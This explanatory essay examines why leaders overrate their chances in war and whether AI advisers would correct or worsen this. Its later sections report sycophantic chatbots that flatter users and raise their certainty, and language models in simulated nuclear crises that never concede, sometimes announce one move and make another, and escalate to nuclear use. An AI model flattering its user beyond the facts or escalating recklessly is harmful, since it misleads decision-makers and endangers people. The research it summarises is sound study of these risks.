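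The type of government also seems to matter. In *Democracies at War* (2002), Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that democracies won 93 per cent of the wars they started between 1816 and 1987, while dictatorships won about 60 per cent. They argued that elected leaders choose their wars more carefully because a defeat could cost them their office. However, the figure for democracies comes from a small number of wars.

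Win rates are a poor measure of how accurately leaders judge their chances, because they also depend on how good the odds must look before a leader will attack. Suppose a government always overestimates its chances by 20 points, but attacks only when it puts them at 95 per cent or more. It will still win at least three-quarters of its wars on average. An unbiased government may lose most of its wars if it is willing to fight at a 40 per cent chance because peace looks worse. Japan's leaders in 1941 accepted poor odds for that reason.

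Attackers since 1945 have lost most of their wars, so if they generally wanted at least even odds, they must have overestimated their chances on average. But selection could also produce this overestimate. In the example with three possible estimates, attackers want a better than 60 per cent chance of winning, believe they have a 70 per cent chance, and win half the time.

Democracies could win nearly every war they start and still make large errors in predicting how long those wars will last and what they will cost. A researcher who recorded only which army was beaten would count the invasion of Iraq as an American victory, although the war cost more than ten times the budget director's estimate.

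### Evidence that could separate bias from selection

Forecasts by leaders who considered war and chose not to fight would be especially useful. The table compares governments whose estimates of their chance of winning are right on average with governments whose estimates are all 20 percentage points higher. In both columns, the true chance of winning is 50 per cent, and governments attack only when they estimate it at more than 60 per cent.

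| | No general bias | General bias of 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Possible estimates | 30%, 50%, 70% | 50%, 70%, 90% |
| Share of governments that attack | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Average estimate among attackers | 70% | 80% |
| Average estimate among those that stay at peace | 40% | 50% |
| Average estimate among all governments | 50% | 70% |

Attackers are too optimistic whether or not governments have a general bias, so a study of attackers alone cannot easily separate the two explanations. The difference appears when peaceful governments are included, because they underestimate their chances by enough to cancel out the attackers' errors if there is no general bias, but not if there is one.

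Researchers cannot score a forecast of a war that did not happen, but they can check some of the beliefs behind it. In 1962, American intelligence greatly underestimated the Soviet force in Cuba. This error made an invasion look safer than it was, yet Kennedy did not invade. If selection were the whole explanation, errors in peaceful crises should more often make war look too dangerous. One error proves little, but archives may hold many estimates of enemy troops, weapons and mobilisation times that researchers could compare between crises that ended in war and those that did not.

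Experiments avoid the problem by measuring every participant. In the 2006 war game, all the players predicted their rank before any of them attacked, and the men still overrated themselves. Forecasts by people who had no say in the decision can also help, although in 2022 many outsiders, like Russia, wrongly expected Kyiv to fall quickly.

The timing of a leader's forecast also matters. In *The Rubicon Theory of War*, Johnson and Dominic Tierney try to explain why states that are fearful in peacetime become overconfident on the eve of war. They draw on psychological research suggesting that people are prone to different biases before and after they make a decision. If they are right, some overconfidence results from the decision for war rather than causing it. Putin's forecast that the war would last a few weeks, for instance, dates from the day of the invasion. A private forecast from months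 earlier would be better evidence of why he chose to invade.

### Johnson and Fowler's model

If overconfidence leads to costly mistakes, natural selection might be expected to have removed it. Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, used a mathematical model to show how it could survive. Two individuals each decide whether to claim a prize worth *r*:

- If neither claims it, both get nothing.
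- If only one claims it, that individual gets *r* without a fight.
- If both claim it, they fight. Each pays a cost *c*, and the stronger one gets *r*.

Each individual claims the prize if it believes it is the stronger of the two. It misjudges its rival's strength by a random error, and it adds a fixed amount, *k*, to its own strength. It therefore makes a claim when:

own strength + *k* > rival's strength + error

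An individual is overconfident if *k* is above zero, accurate about itself if *k* is zero, and underconfident if *k* is below zero. Individuals that gain more have more offspring or more imitators, so the values of *k* that bring the largest gains spread.

When the errors follow a normal distribution, overconfidence spreads if the ratio of prize to cost, *r*/*c*, is above about 0.7. Underconfidence spreads below that threshold, and accurate self-assessment lasts only if the ratio is exactly at it. In a simpler version of the model, all errors are the same size and are equally likely to be overestimates or underestimates. Overconfidence is then certain to take over only if *r*/*c* is above 1.5. Between 1/3 and 1.5, overconfident and underconfident individuals can coexist.

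Overconfidence can pay because a stronger but cautious rival sometimes leaves the prize unclaimed. Suppose that an individual would have a 40 per cent chance of winning a fight, and that there is a 30 per cent chance its rival will stay away. The average value of making a claim is:

0.3*r* + 0.7(0.4*r* − *c*) = 0.58*r* − 0.7*c*

If the cost is 1, a claim is worth +0.46 when the prize is 2 and −0.41 when the prize is 0.5. An individual that knows it is probably weaker makes no claim in either case, while a sufficiently overconfident one makes a claim in both. The overconfident individual therefore does better than the other when the prize is 2 and worse when it is 0.5.

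The accurate individual misses the larger prize only because its decision rule leaves out the prize's value. Someone who knew the odds and weighed them against the value of each prize would claim the prize of 2 and leave the prize of 0.5, doing better than both the accurate and the overconfident individual. Johnson and Fowler describe overconfidence as a short cut that leads to much the same behaviour as this harder calculation. Such a short cut might have suited people who had to decide quickly. A government with a general staff and months to prepare can do the calculation, and if it does, it gains nothing in this model from a false belief about its strength.

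In the model, the bias also grows when individuals know less about their rivals. If the prize is large enough compared with the cost, Johnson and Fowler therefore expect overconfidence to be especially common in international relations, where leaders must judge distant countries with unfamiliar cultures. If the cost is too high, the same uncertainty should lead to exaggerated caution.

Johnson and Fowler suggest that overconfidence could spread through learning and imitation as well as inheritance. An inherited bias could last long after it stopped being useful, whereas leaders who learn from one another's results should become less confident as wars become more damaging. Ethical Systems reports that researchers have found significant differences in overconfidence between cultures, which suggests that inheritance is not the whole explanation.

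### A simulation of overconfident states

In *Fortune Favours the Bold*, Johnson and colleagues simulated wars between 50 states on a grid of 900 provinces. Each state had a confidence factor, by which it multiplied its own resources when it judged its chances. A factor above 1 made it overconfident. States always saw their rivals' resources accurately. Each round had five steps:

1. Every state collected resources from its provinces.
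2. It attacked the neighbour it thought it was most likely to beat, if it put its chances above 50 per cent.
3. It divided its resources among all its wars.
4. The resources that each side really had determined its chance of winning.
5. The winner took a province from the loser. If a state lost its capital, its remaining provinces became independent.

The states began with a median confidence factor of 1. Overconfident states usually came to dominate, though extremely overconfident ones did badly. The researchers tried all 162 combinations of several alternative settings, and the median factor at the end was above 1 each time, averaging about 1.6. If two neighbours were equally strong, a state with that factor would think it had 62 per cent of their combined resources.

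Part of the explanation is what Johnson and colleagues call the lottery effect. Overconfident states fight more wars, so a few of them win several in a row and grow large. Overconfident states are also more likely to attack a weak neighbour at the same time as another state does, so the victim has to divide its forces.

The lottery effect can make overconfidence common among surviving states without making it a good policy for a typical state. Suppose eight bold states each fight up to three wars at even odds, doubling in size with each win and disappearing if they lose. On average, seven disappear and one survives at eight times its original size. The survivor may then be the largest state, but it has only as much territory as the eight had together at the start. In the simulation, however, early winners did gain a real advantage, because their extra resources made later wars easier to win.

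### Washington and the American Revolution

*Strategic Instincts* adds historical evidence that confidence can be an advantage. George Washington lost most of his battles against the British and struggled to keep an army in the field. Johnson argues that Washington's great confidence, which may have been overconfidence, kept him fighting and helped him win. Johnson's main example is the December 1776 raid across the Delaware River, which revived the American cause.

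Confidence could help a weaker army in ways that the models leave out. *Is Military Incompetence Adaptive?* describes the anthropologist Richard Wrangham's proposals that people who are too sure of victory may fight with more resolve and may deceive their opponents about their strength. The British commander, William Howe, may also have been too cautious. Johnson quotes the historian Joseph Ellis, who thinks Howe could probably have won the war in November 1776 with more aggressive tactics. Howe would then resemble the stronger rival in Johnson and Fowler's model who leaves the prize unclaimed.

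However, the raid does not show that Washington overestimated his chances. A week earlier he had written to one of his brothers that, without an urgent effort to recruit a new army, "the game is pretty near up". He may have attacked because he knew he was close to defeat. He also had good reason to keep fighting if he thought he could outlast the British, as North Vietnam later outlasted the Americans. To measure what confidence contributed, researchers would have to compare Washington with equally confident rebels who lost. Even if confidence helped him persist in a war already under way, it might not help a leader deciding whether to start one.

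### Whether the advantages carry over to modern war

In *Do Biases Favor Hawks?*, Hanson asks whether the advantages that such biases gave our ancestors are larger or smaller in foreign policy. The simulation probably makes them look larger than they are today, because a state that wins a war gains a province and can use its resources in the next round, as if the enemy always gave up after losing the battle. In Iraq, however, American forces beat the army in 2003 and then faced years of insurgency.

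The main simulations also assumed that states lost nothing by fighting except territory. When Johnson and colleagues added a cost of fighting, overconfidence became less of an advantage, and once the cost was high enough it was no advantage at all. They also found that overconfidence helps more if states generally wait for good odds before attacking. But waiting for good odds is too cautious only if the cost of fighting is low. In the example from earlier sections, where fighting costs 40 and the true chance of victory must be above 70 per cent to justify war, states are right to wait. A government that overestimates its chances by 20 points would attack when its true chance was just over 50 per cent, and would lose almost 40 on average.

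War also no longer removes cautious states as it does in the simulation. Few states have disappeared through conquest since 1945, and defensive alliances, which the simulation leaves out, protect many weak ones. Johnson and colleagues think overconfidence probably stopped benefiting states as norms against conquest, nationalist insurgencies and a lower tolerance for casualties made war less worthwhile. Johnson and Fowler suggest that the bias may now do harm in war.

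Overconfidence might benefit leaders even when it harms their countries. Soldiers and taxpayers bear most of the costs of a war, while a victory can make a leader popular and secure. The ratio of prize to cost may therefore be well above 0.7 for the leader and well below it for the country. But leaders sometimes bear heavy costs too. Saddam Hussein lost power and then his life after he misjudged the United States.

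Johnson suggests in *Strategic Instincts* that overconfidence could help the United States keep its position against China, although he recognises that it could also make war more likely. A nuclear war would harm both countries far more than either could gain, and in Johnson and Fowler's model underconfidence is the better strategy when the possible loss is so much larger than the possible gain. Overconfidence might help in bargaining over trade or influence, where failure does less harm. But American leaders might stay overconfident if a dispute over Taiwan turned into a military crisis.

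## Whether command of powerful AI would reduce or increase overconfidence

A leader could use powerful AI as an adviser, as part of the armed forces, or both. An AI adviser might correct the leader's view of an enemy or make it less accurate through flattery. Armed forces that relied on AI would change the balance of power, and the leader would have to judge by how much.

The first argument that AI would make leaders more realistic is that the best systems now forecast roughly as well as the best people. An AI system will also give a probability for any forecast, so a president need not guess what a general means by a "fair chance". It can look for faults in a plan with little effort and, unlike an adviser, it has no career to protect. A system with the plan and a map could have shown Kennedy in seconds that the exiles at the Bay of Pigs could not escape to the mountains.

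One argument that AI would make leaders more overconfident is that it may flatter them. Developers train AI systems partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like to hear that they are right. A leader whose AI does the work of staff officers and soldiers also needs the consent of fewer people, and faster planning and fighting may leave less time for second thoughts. Finally, a government with a new kind of military power has no past wars from which to learn that power's limits.

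### AI forecasts of world events

ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. It uses a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty, and lower scores are better. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports a score of 0.117 for a leading model released in October 2024 and 0.102 for one tested a year later, when superforecasters were still 0.017 ahead. By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

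The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It acknowledges that this estimate grows less reliable over time. *Not So Fast*, by the superforecasters' own firm, Good Judgment, emphasizes this weakness, though the firm has an interest in the matter.

Contests in which people and AI answer the same questions avoid this problem, and they also show rough parity. In summer 2026 a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily produce. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual AI system. The gap between the teams a year earlier was about 20 points, according to Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). An AI also won another contest, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, for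 the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

These scores also suggest that the best systems are much better calibrated than the officials Friedman surveyed, whose 90 per cent judgements would earn a Brier score of 0.354. A forecaster that overconfident about everything could not score close to 0.1. But the questions were different, so these figures don't measure how far AI would beat officials on the same list.

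Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters can see the market's current price. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had reliably beaten that price. A system could therefore do well on these questions by staying close to what other people already think, but a leader planning a secret attack has no market price for it to copy.

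Such a leader also needs a conditional forecast of what would follow an attack. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in tests the institute ran about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still worse at conditional questions than the best superforecasters.

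Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose a government will attack only if its spies find that the enemy's army is falling apart. The forecast "if we attack, the enemy will probably collapse" may then be correct, but only because an attack would be a sign that the enemy was already collapsing. It does not mean that attacking today would cause a collapse. To study whether AI can tell what a decision would cause from what it would only be a sign of, the institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

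An AI adviser would also depend on the information it received. If officers at each level of command had exaggerated their army's readiness, an AI that saw only the final report would start from the same inflated figure as the leader. It could judge readiness more accurately if it also had fuel records or maintenance logs, but officers who feared the leader might falsify those as well.

A leader could misuse even unbiased forecasts by picking the most favourable one. If ten AI systems each estimated the chance of victory, and each estimate was equally likely to be 20 percentage points too low, correct or 20 points too high, with independent errors, there would be a 98 per cent chance that at least one was 20 points too high. Real systems learn from much of the same text, so their errors are probably not independent, but a leader who keeps asking different systems will often get a welcome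 answer.

A good forecast does not help a leader who is willing to fight at poor odds, as Japan's leaders were in 1941 and President Lyndon Johnson was in 1965.

### Chatbots that agree with their users

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with and flatter its user beyond what the facts support. Researchers have studied it mostly in chatbots built on large language models, which are AI systems trained on text.

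An agreeable chatbot can mislead people without telling them anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) showed this with a puzzle in which people try to work out a rule for sets of three numbers. Everyone began with the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but many people guess something narrower, such as even numbers that rise by two.

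Suppose someone thinks these two rules are equally likely, and that one in ten random sets of even numbers rises by two. The chatbot offers 8-10-12. If it had picked that set at random, then by Bayes' rule the chance of the narrower rule would rise from 50 to 91 per cent, and a second such example would raise it to 99. But if the chatbot picks examples because they fit the person's guess, it will offer 8-10-12 whichever rule is true, so the examples are no evidence and the chance should stay at 50 per cent.

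A president who asks an AI for signs that an enemy regime is close to collapse could make the same mistake. Every report on the AI's list might be true, but the list would leave out signs that the regime was stable.

Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people, who each went through three rounds with a chatbot. The researchers varied how it chose its examples:

| How the chatbot behaved | Share who found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
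|---|---|---|
| Offered random sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Offered sets that contradicted the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Offered sets that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Had no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The difference in how often people found the rule after seeing confirming or contradicting examples was not statistically significant. The clearest result is that people using the ordinary chatbot found the rule only a fifth as often as those who saw random examples, yet became more confident. Random examples also seem to have worked better than contradicting ones, perhaps because they showed people what the rule allowed instead of only what was wrong with their guess. If that holds for military advice, a leader would do better to ask an AI for evidence before revealing a preferred plan than to ask it to criticize the plan afterwards.

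*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. The researchers told some chatbots to support the user's view and others to challenge it. A control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs instead (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*).

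Short conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain. They also increased overplacement, leading people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effect on their views. But people preferred the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased, while considering the critical ones highly biased. Easily obtained criticism of a war plan will not help much if the leader dismisses the critic as biased.

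*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that a chatbot's advice moved people away from their first inclination. About 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger, or what a company would earn. They first said which way they were leaning. Before some decisions they then talked to an ordinary chatbot, before others to one instructed to be more sycophantic, and before the rest to nobody.

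The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions made choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it than without a chat, or about 0.11 on each side. The estimate falls to 0.13 when it uses people's certainty about their choices instead of the yes-or-no choices themselves. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann asked to predict the result, 82 per cent expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

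Their explanation is that even a flattering chatbot mentions facts and objections that people have overlooked. On tasks with a correct answer, people's errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations after they used the ordinary chatbot.

### Why the experiments reached different results

The three experiments made different comparisons. Batista and Griffiths compared an ordinary chatbot with unbiased evidence, which is a high standard. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with receiving no advice, which is easier to improve on. Rathje and colleagues found their effects with chatbots instructed to agree. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the unprompted chatbots in the Rathje study did not affect political attitudes.

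In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, people who leaned towards a higher choice ended up 0.11 standard deviations lower if they used the ordinary chatbot than if they used none, but only 0.01 lower if they used the more sycophantic version. A researcher who compared only the two chatbots would correctly find that the extra sycophancy pushed people towards their first leaning by about 0.10 standard deviations, but could not see that even the more sycophantic chatbot left people no more extreme than no advice did.

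The topics also differed. A chatbot can easily supply a missing fact about tax or investment, whereas most people have already heard the main arguments about gun control. In the number puzzle, the useful information was an example that contradicted the person's guess, and the ordinary chatbot rarely seems to have provided one. A decision for war involves all these kinds of question. An AI might correct a president's figure for a missile's range and still reinforce the president's belief that the enemy will give up.

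In all three experiments, people became more certain after using an agreeable chatbot. Those who learned something may have had good reason to be more certain. With Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot, accuracy and certainty both rose, but their measures do not show whether certainty rose too much. The more sycophantic version is more worrying because it raised certainty further but seems to have improved accuracy less, a combination that leads to overprecision.

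The studies also seem to disagree about whether people want flattery. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred a chatbot that agreed with them to one that challenged them. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people thought the more sycophantic chatbot was less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both findings could be true if people like some agreement but notice when there is too much. Market competition might then keep ordinary chatbots from becoming extremely flattering, but it would not produce the harsh critic that a leader with a bad plan needs.

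Without AI, leaders would usually still get advice from people, who rarely give them a random sample of the evidence. Even a mildly flattering chatbot might have given Saddam Hussein better advice than his frightened generals did, but it would probably have given Donald Trump worse advice about regime change in Iran than the CIA's director did.

### Fewer people to persuade and less time to doubt

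A leader needs other people to plan and fight a war, and each of them might notice a mistake. In the earlier example of ten advisers who speak freely, the chance that nobody mentions a fatal flaw is 0.6 per cent. With only three such advisers, it is 22 per cent.

Replacing the other seven with AI might not restore the protection. If they are copies of one model, they will tend to miss the same flaws. If the seven copies always noticed the same flaws, and each was as good as a human adviser, they would reduce the risk only from 22 to 13 per cent. A much better model could more than make up for the missing people. If it had a 90 per cent chance of noticing the flaw and always reported it, the risk would fall to 2 per cent.

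But people can also refuse to take part, which protects against a leader who has heard the objection and ignored it. The historical evidence on how often this prevents war is mixed. In the decades before 1914, Germany's political leaders repeatedly refused to start the preventive wars that their generals wanted. By contrast, the American officials who doubted the Bay of Pigs landing and the war with Iran went along with the president. Refusal seems to have mattered most when the people refusing had authority of their own. AI that did the work of staff officers would not remove the authority of a chancellor or a parliament. But if it also did the work of soldiers, fewer families would have relatives fighting in a war, and politicians might find it easier to agree to one.

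Speed is a separate danger. Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, cites James Johnson's book *AI and the Bomb* (2023), which argues that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence partly by leaving less time for decisions. If the Cuban missile crisis had lasted an hour instead of days, Kennedy might have followed his first inclination and bombed the missile sites.

AI could also give leaders more time to think. If a staff can draw up a plan in a day instead of a month, it can spend the rest of the month looking for faults. Whether it does so depends on the leader. George W. Bush had 16 months between ordering plans for the invasion of Iraq and launching it, yet his administration did not produce a realistic plan for the occupation. Faster systems may instead encourage leaders to confuse quick results with success, as critics say happened when Maven sped up the bombing of Iran.

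### New power with no record in war

An army learns its limits partly by fighting. Planners in 1914 could study the Russo-Japanese War, even if some drew the wrong lessons from it. A government with a much more powerful kind of AI could study exercises and simulations, but no war in which a capable enemy had tried to defeat that AI.

This could lead to more mistaken wars even if the government had no general tendency to overrate itself. Suppose its true chance of victory is 50 per cent, it attacks only if it estimates the chance at more than 60 per cent, and its estimates are normally distributed around the truth. If experience keeps the standard deviation of its errors down to 5 points, it will attack about 2 per cent of the time. If the standard deviation is 20 points, it will attack about 31 per cent of the time, and when it does, it will put its chance of victory at about 73 per cent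 on average. Ignorance therefore makes the selection effect worse. Larger errors would also stop some governments from fighting wars they would win.

American leaders in 2003 correctly predicted that their technology would defeat Iraq's army, but misjudged what would follow. Leaders with powerful AI might make the same mistake. AI might also increase overconfidence by making leaders feel powerful. In experiments, feeling powerful made people more overconfident, though none of the experiments involved AI.

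A rival may make the opposite mistake and underestimate the AI. Alexander notes that human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, that year. Underestimated AI could lead to war in the same way a secret alliance can, even if the stronger side judges its own power correctly. The stronger side could demonstrate its AI, but that might reveal how to counter it.

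### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

If leaders hand over some decisions to AI, the system's judgement matters as well as its effect on theirs. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games over 329 turns, and each model played one of those games against a copy of itself. Newer models have since replaced all three.

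On each turn, a model went through three steps:

1. It wrote an assessment of the crisis, of its opponent and of its own abilities.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced what it intended to do and chose what it would really do, which could be different.

The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Both sides moved at the same time, and the more aggressive one gained territory in proportion to the gap between their actions. A lead of 5 points won the game outright.

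No model chose any of the eight actions that made a concession, however badly it was losing. The mildest action any of them took was to return its forces to their starting positions. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon.

Some models also escalated after writing that their judgement might be unreliable. In a game against a copy of itself, Claude wrote that its intellectual approach "may create overconfidence in managing nuclear dynamics", and on the same turn threatened to destroy the other side's cities. In another game, GPT-5.2 wrote that time pressure might bias its assessments towards the worst case, and six turns later chose a campaign of nuclear strikes. Asking an AI, or a general, to list possible biases is evidently not enough if nobody changes the decision in response.

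The clearest case of misplaced confidence came in a game limited to 12 turns. On turn 11, Claude led GPT-5.2 by 3.98 points. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, which Claude read as a sign that its resolve might be weakening. Claude noted that desperation could change GPT-5.2's behaviour, but still predicted only a demonstration nuclear explosion. GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's cities, a move much higher on the scale, and won outright.

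Claude wrongly treated a rival's restraint earlier in the game as good evidence of how it would act at the end. Suppose a rival is equally likely to be one that never escalates and one that escalates only when it is about to lose. Both will hold back for the first ten turns, so the chance of a late attack is still 50 per cent after those turns. An observer who wrongly assumes that a dangerous rival would have had a 20 per cent chance of attacking on each turn will lower that figure to about 10 per cent. Trump may have made a similar mistake when he relied on Iran's mild response in June 2025.

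Across the tournament, Claude's predictions were the most accurate of the three models' and had almost no average bias. GPT-5.2 tended to predict too little aggression and Gemini too much, so the models had no shared tendency towards optimism. Despite its good average record, Claude's prediction was wrong on the turn that decided the game.

Three actions in the tournament became full nuclear attacks, but only one was a model's deliberate choice. Gemini made it on the fourth turn of a game whose instructions warned that the side that hesitated would face total annihilation. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose lesser actions, a final nuclear warning and a campaign of limited strikes. Under the simulation's rules, nuclear-level actions sometimes escalated by accident, and both became full attacks. These two cases show the danger of acting close to the threshold of a full attack more than a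 willingness to destroy the enemy.

The game's rules may explain much of the escalation. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so a concession could not lead to a settlement that left both better off, whereas in a real crisis it can. Some instructions told models that defeat would mean the end of their country. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline and won six of eight when there was one. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

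Payne had no human players for comparison. He cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. That study used older models and, as Payne points out, did not include a long series of moves in which players could build a reputation. Neither study shows how a leader would respond to a model's advice to escalate.

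### Applying the results to heads of government

The volunteers in the three advice experiments worked alone on small tasks. A head of government would usually receive AI advice through officials, who would write the questions, choose which answers to pass on and add their own opinions. They might remove flattery or warnings from the answers. The volunteers also talked to a chatbot for a few minutes at a time, whereas a president might rely on the same system for years and could learn its faults or stop checking its work.

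United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model of how longer chatbot use could affect a user's beliefs. The user suggests an idea, the chatbot agrees, and the user returns with a bolder version. Even someone who reasons perfectly from the evidence can become steadily more confident in a false belief this way. The model shows that this is possible, but it doesn't estimate how often it happens to people who also have generals, diplomats and newspapers to contradict them.

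A closer test would use officials and real plans. Researchers could disguise old military operations whose results are known and ask officials for private estimates of success. They could then randomly assign each official an AI adviser, a human critic or neither, and ask for a second estimate. Comparing the second estimates with the results would show whether AI made officials more accurate or only more certain. The test would not show what happens when the person consulting the AI can dismiss everyone who runs it.

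The power to set an AI's instructions may matter more than how flattering an ordinary chatbot is. Conlon and Schwardmann made a chatbot more sycophantic just by changing its written instructions. Saddam Hussein's secretary told commanders to keep the president happy. A similar official could give an AI the same instruction, and the leader might never find out.
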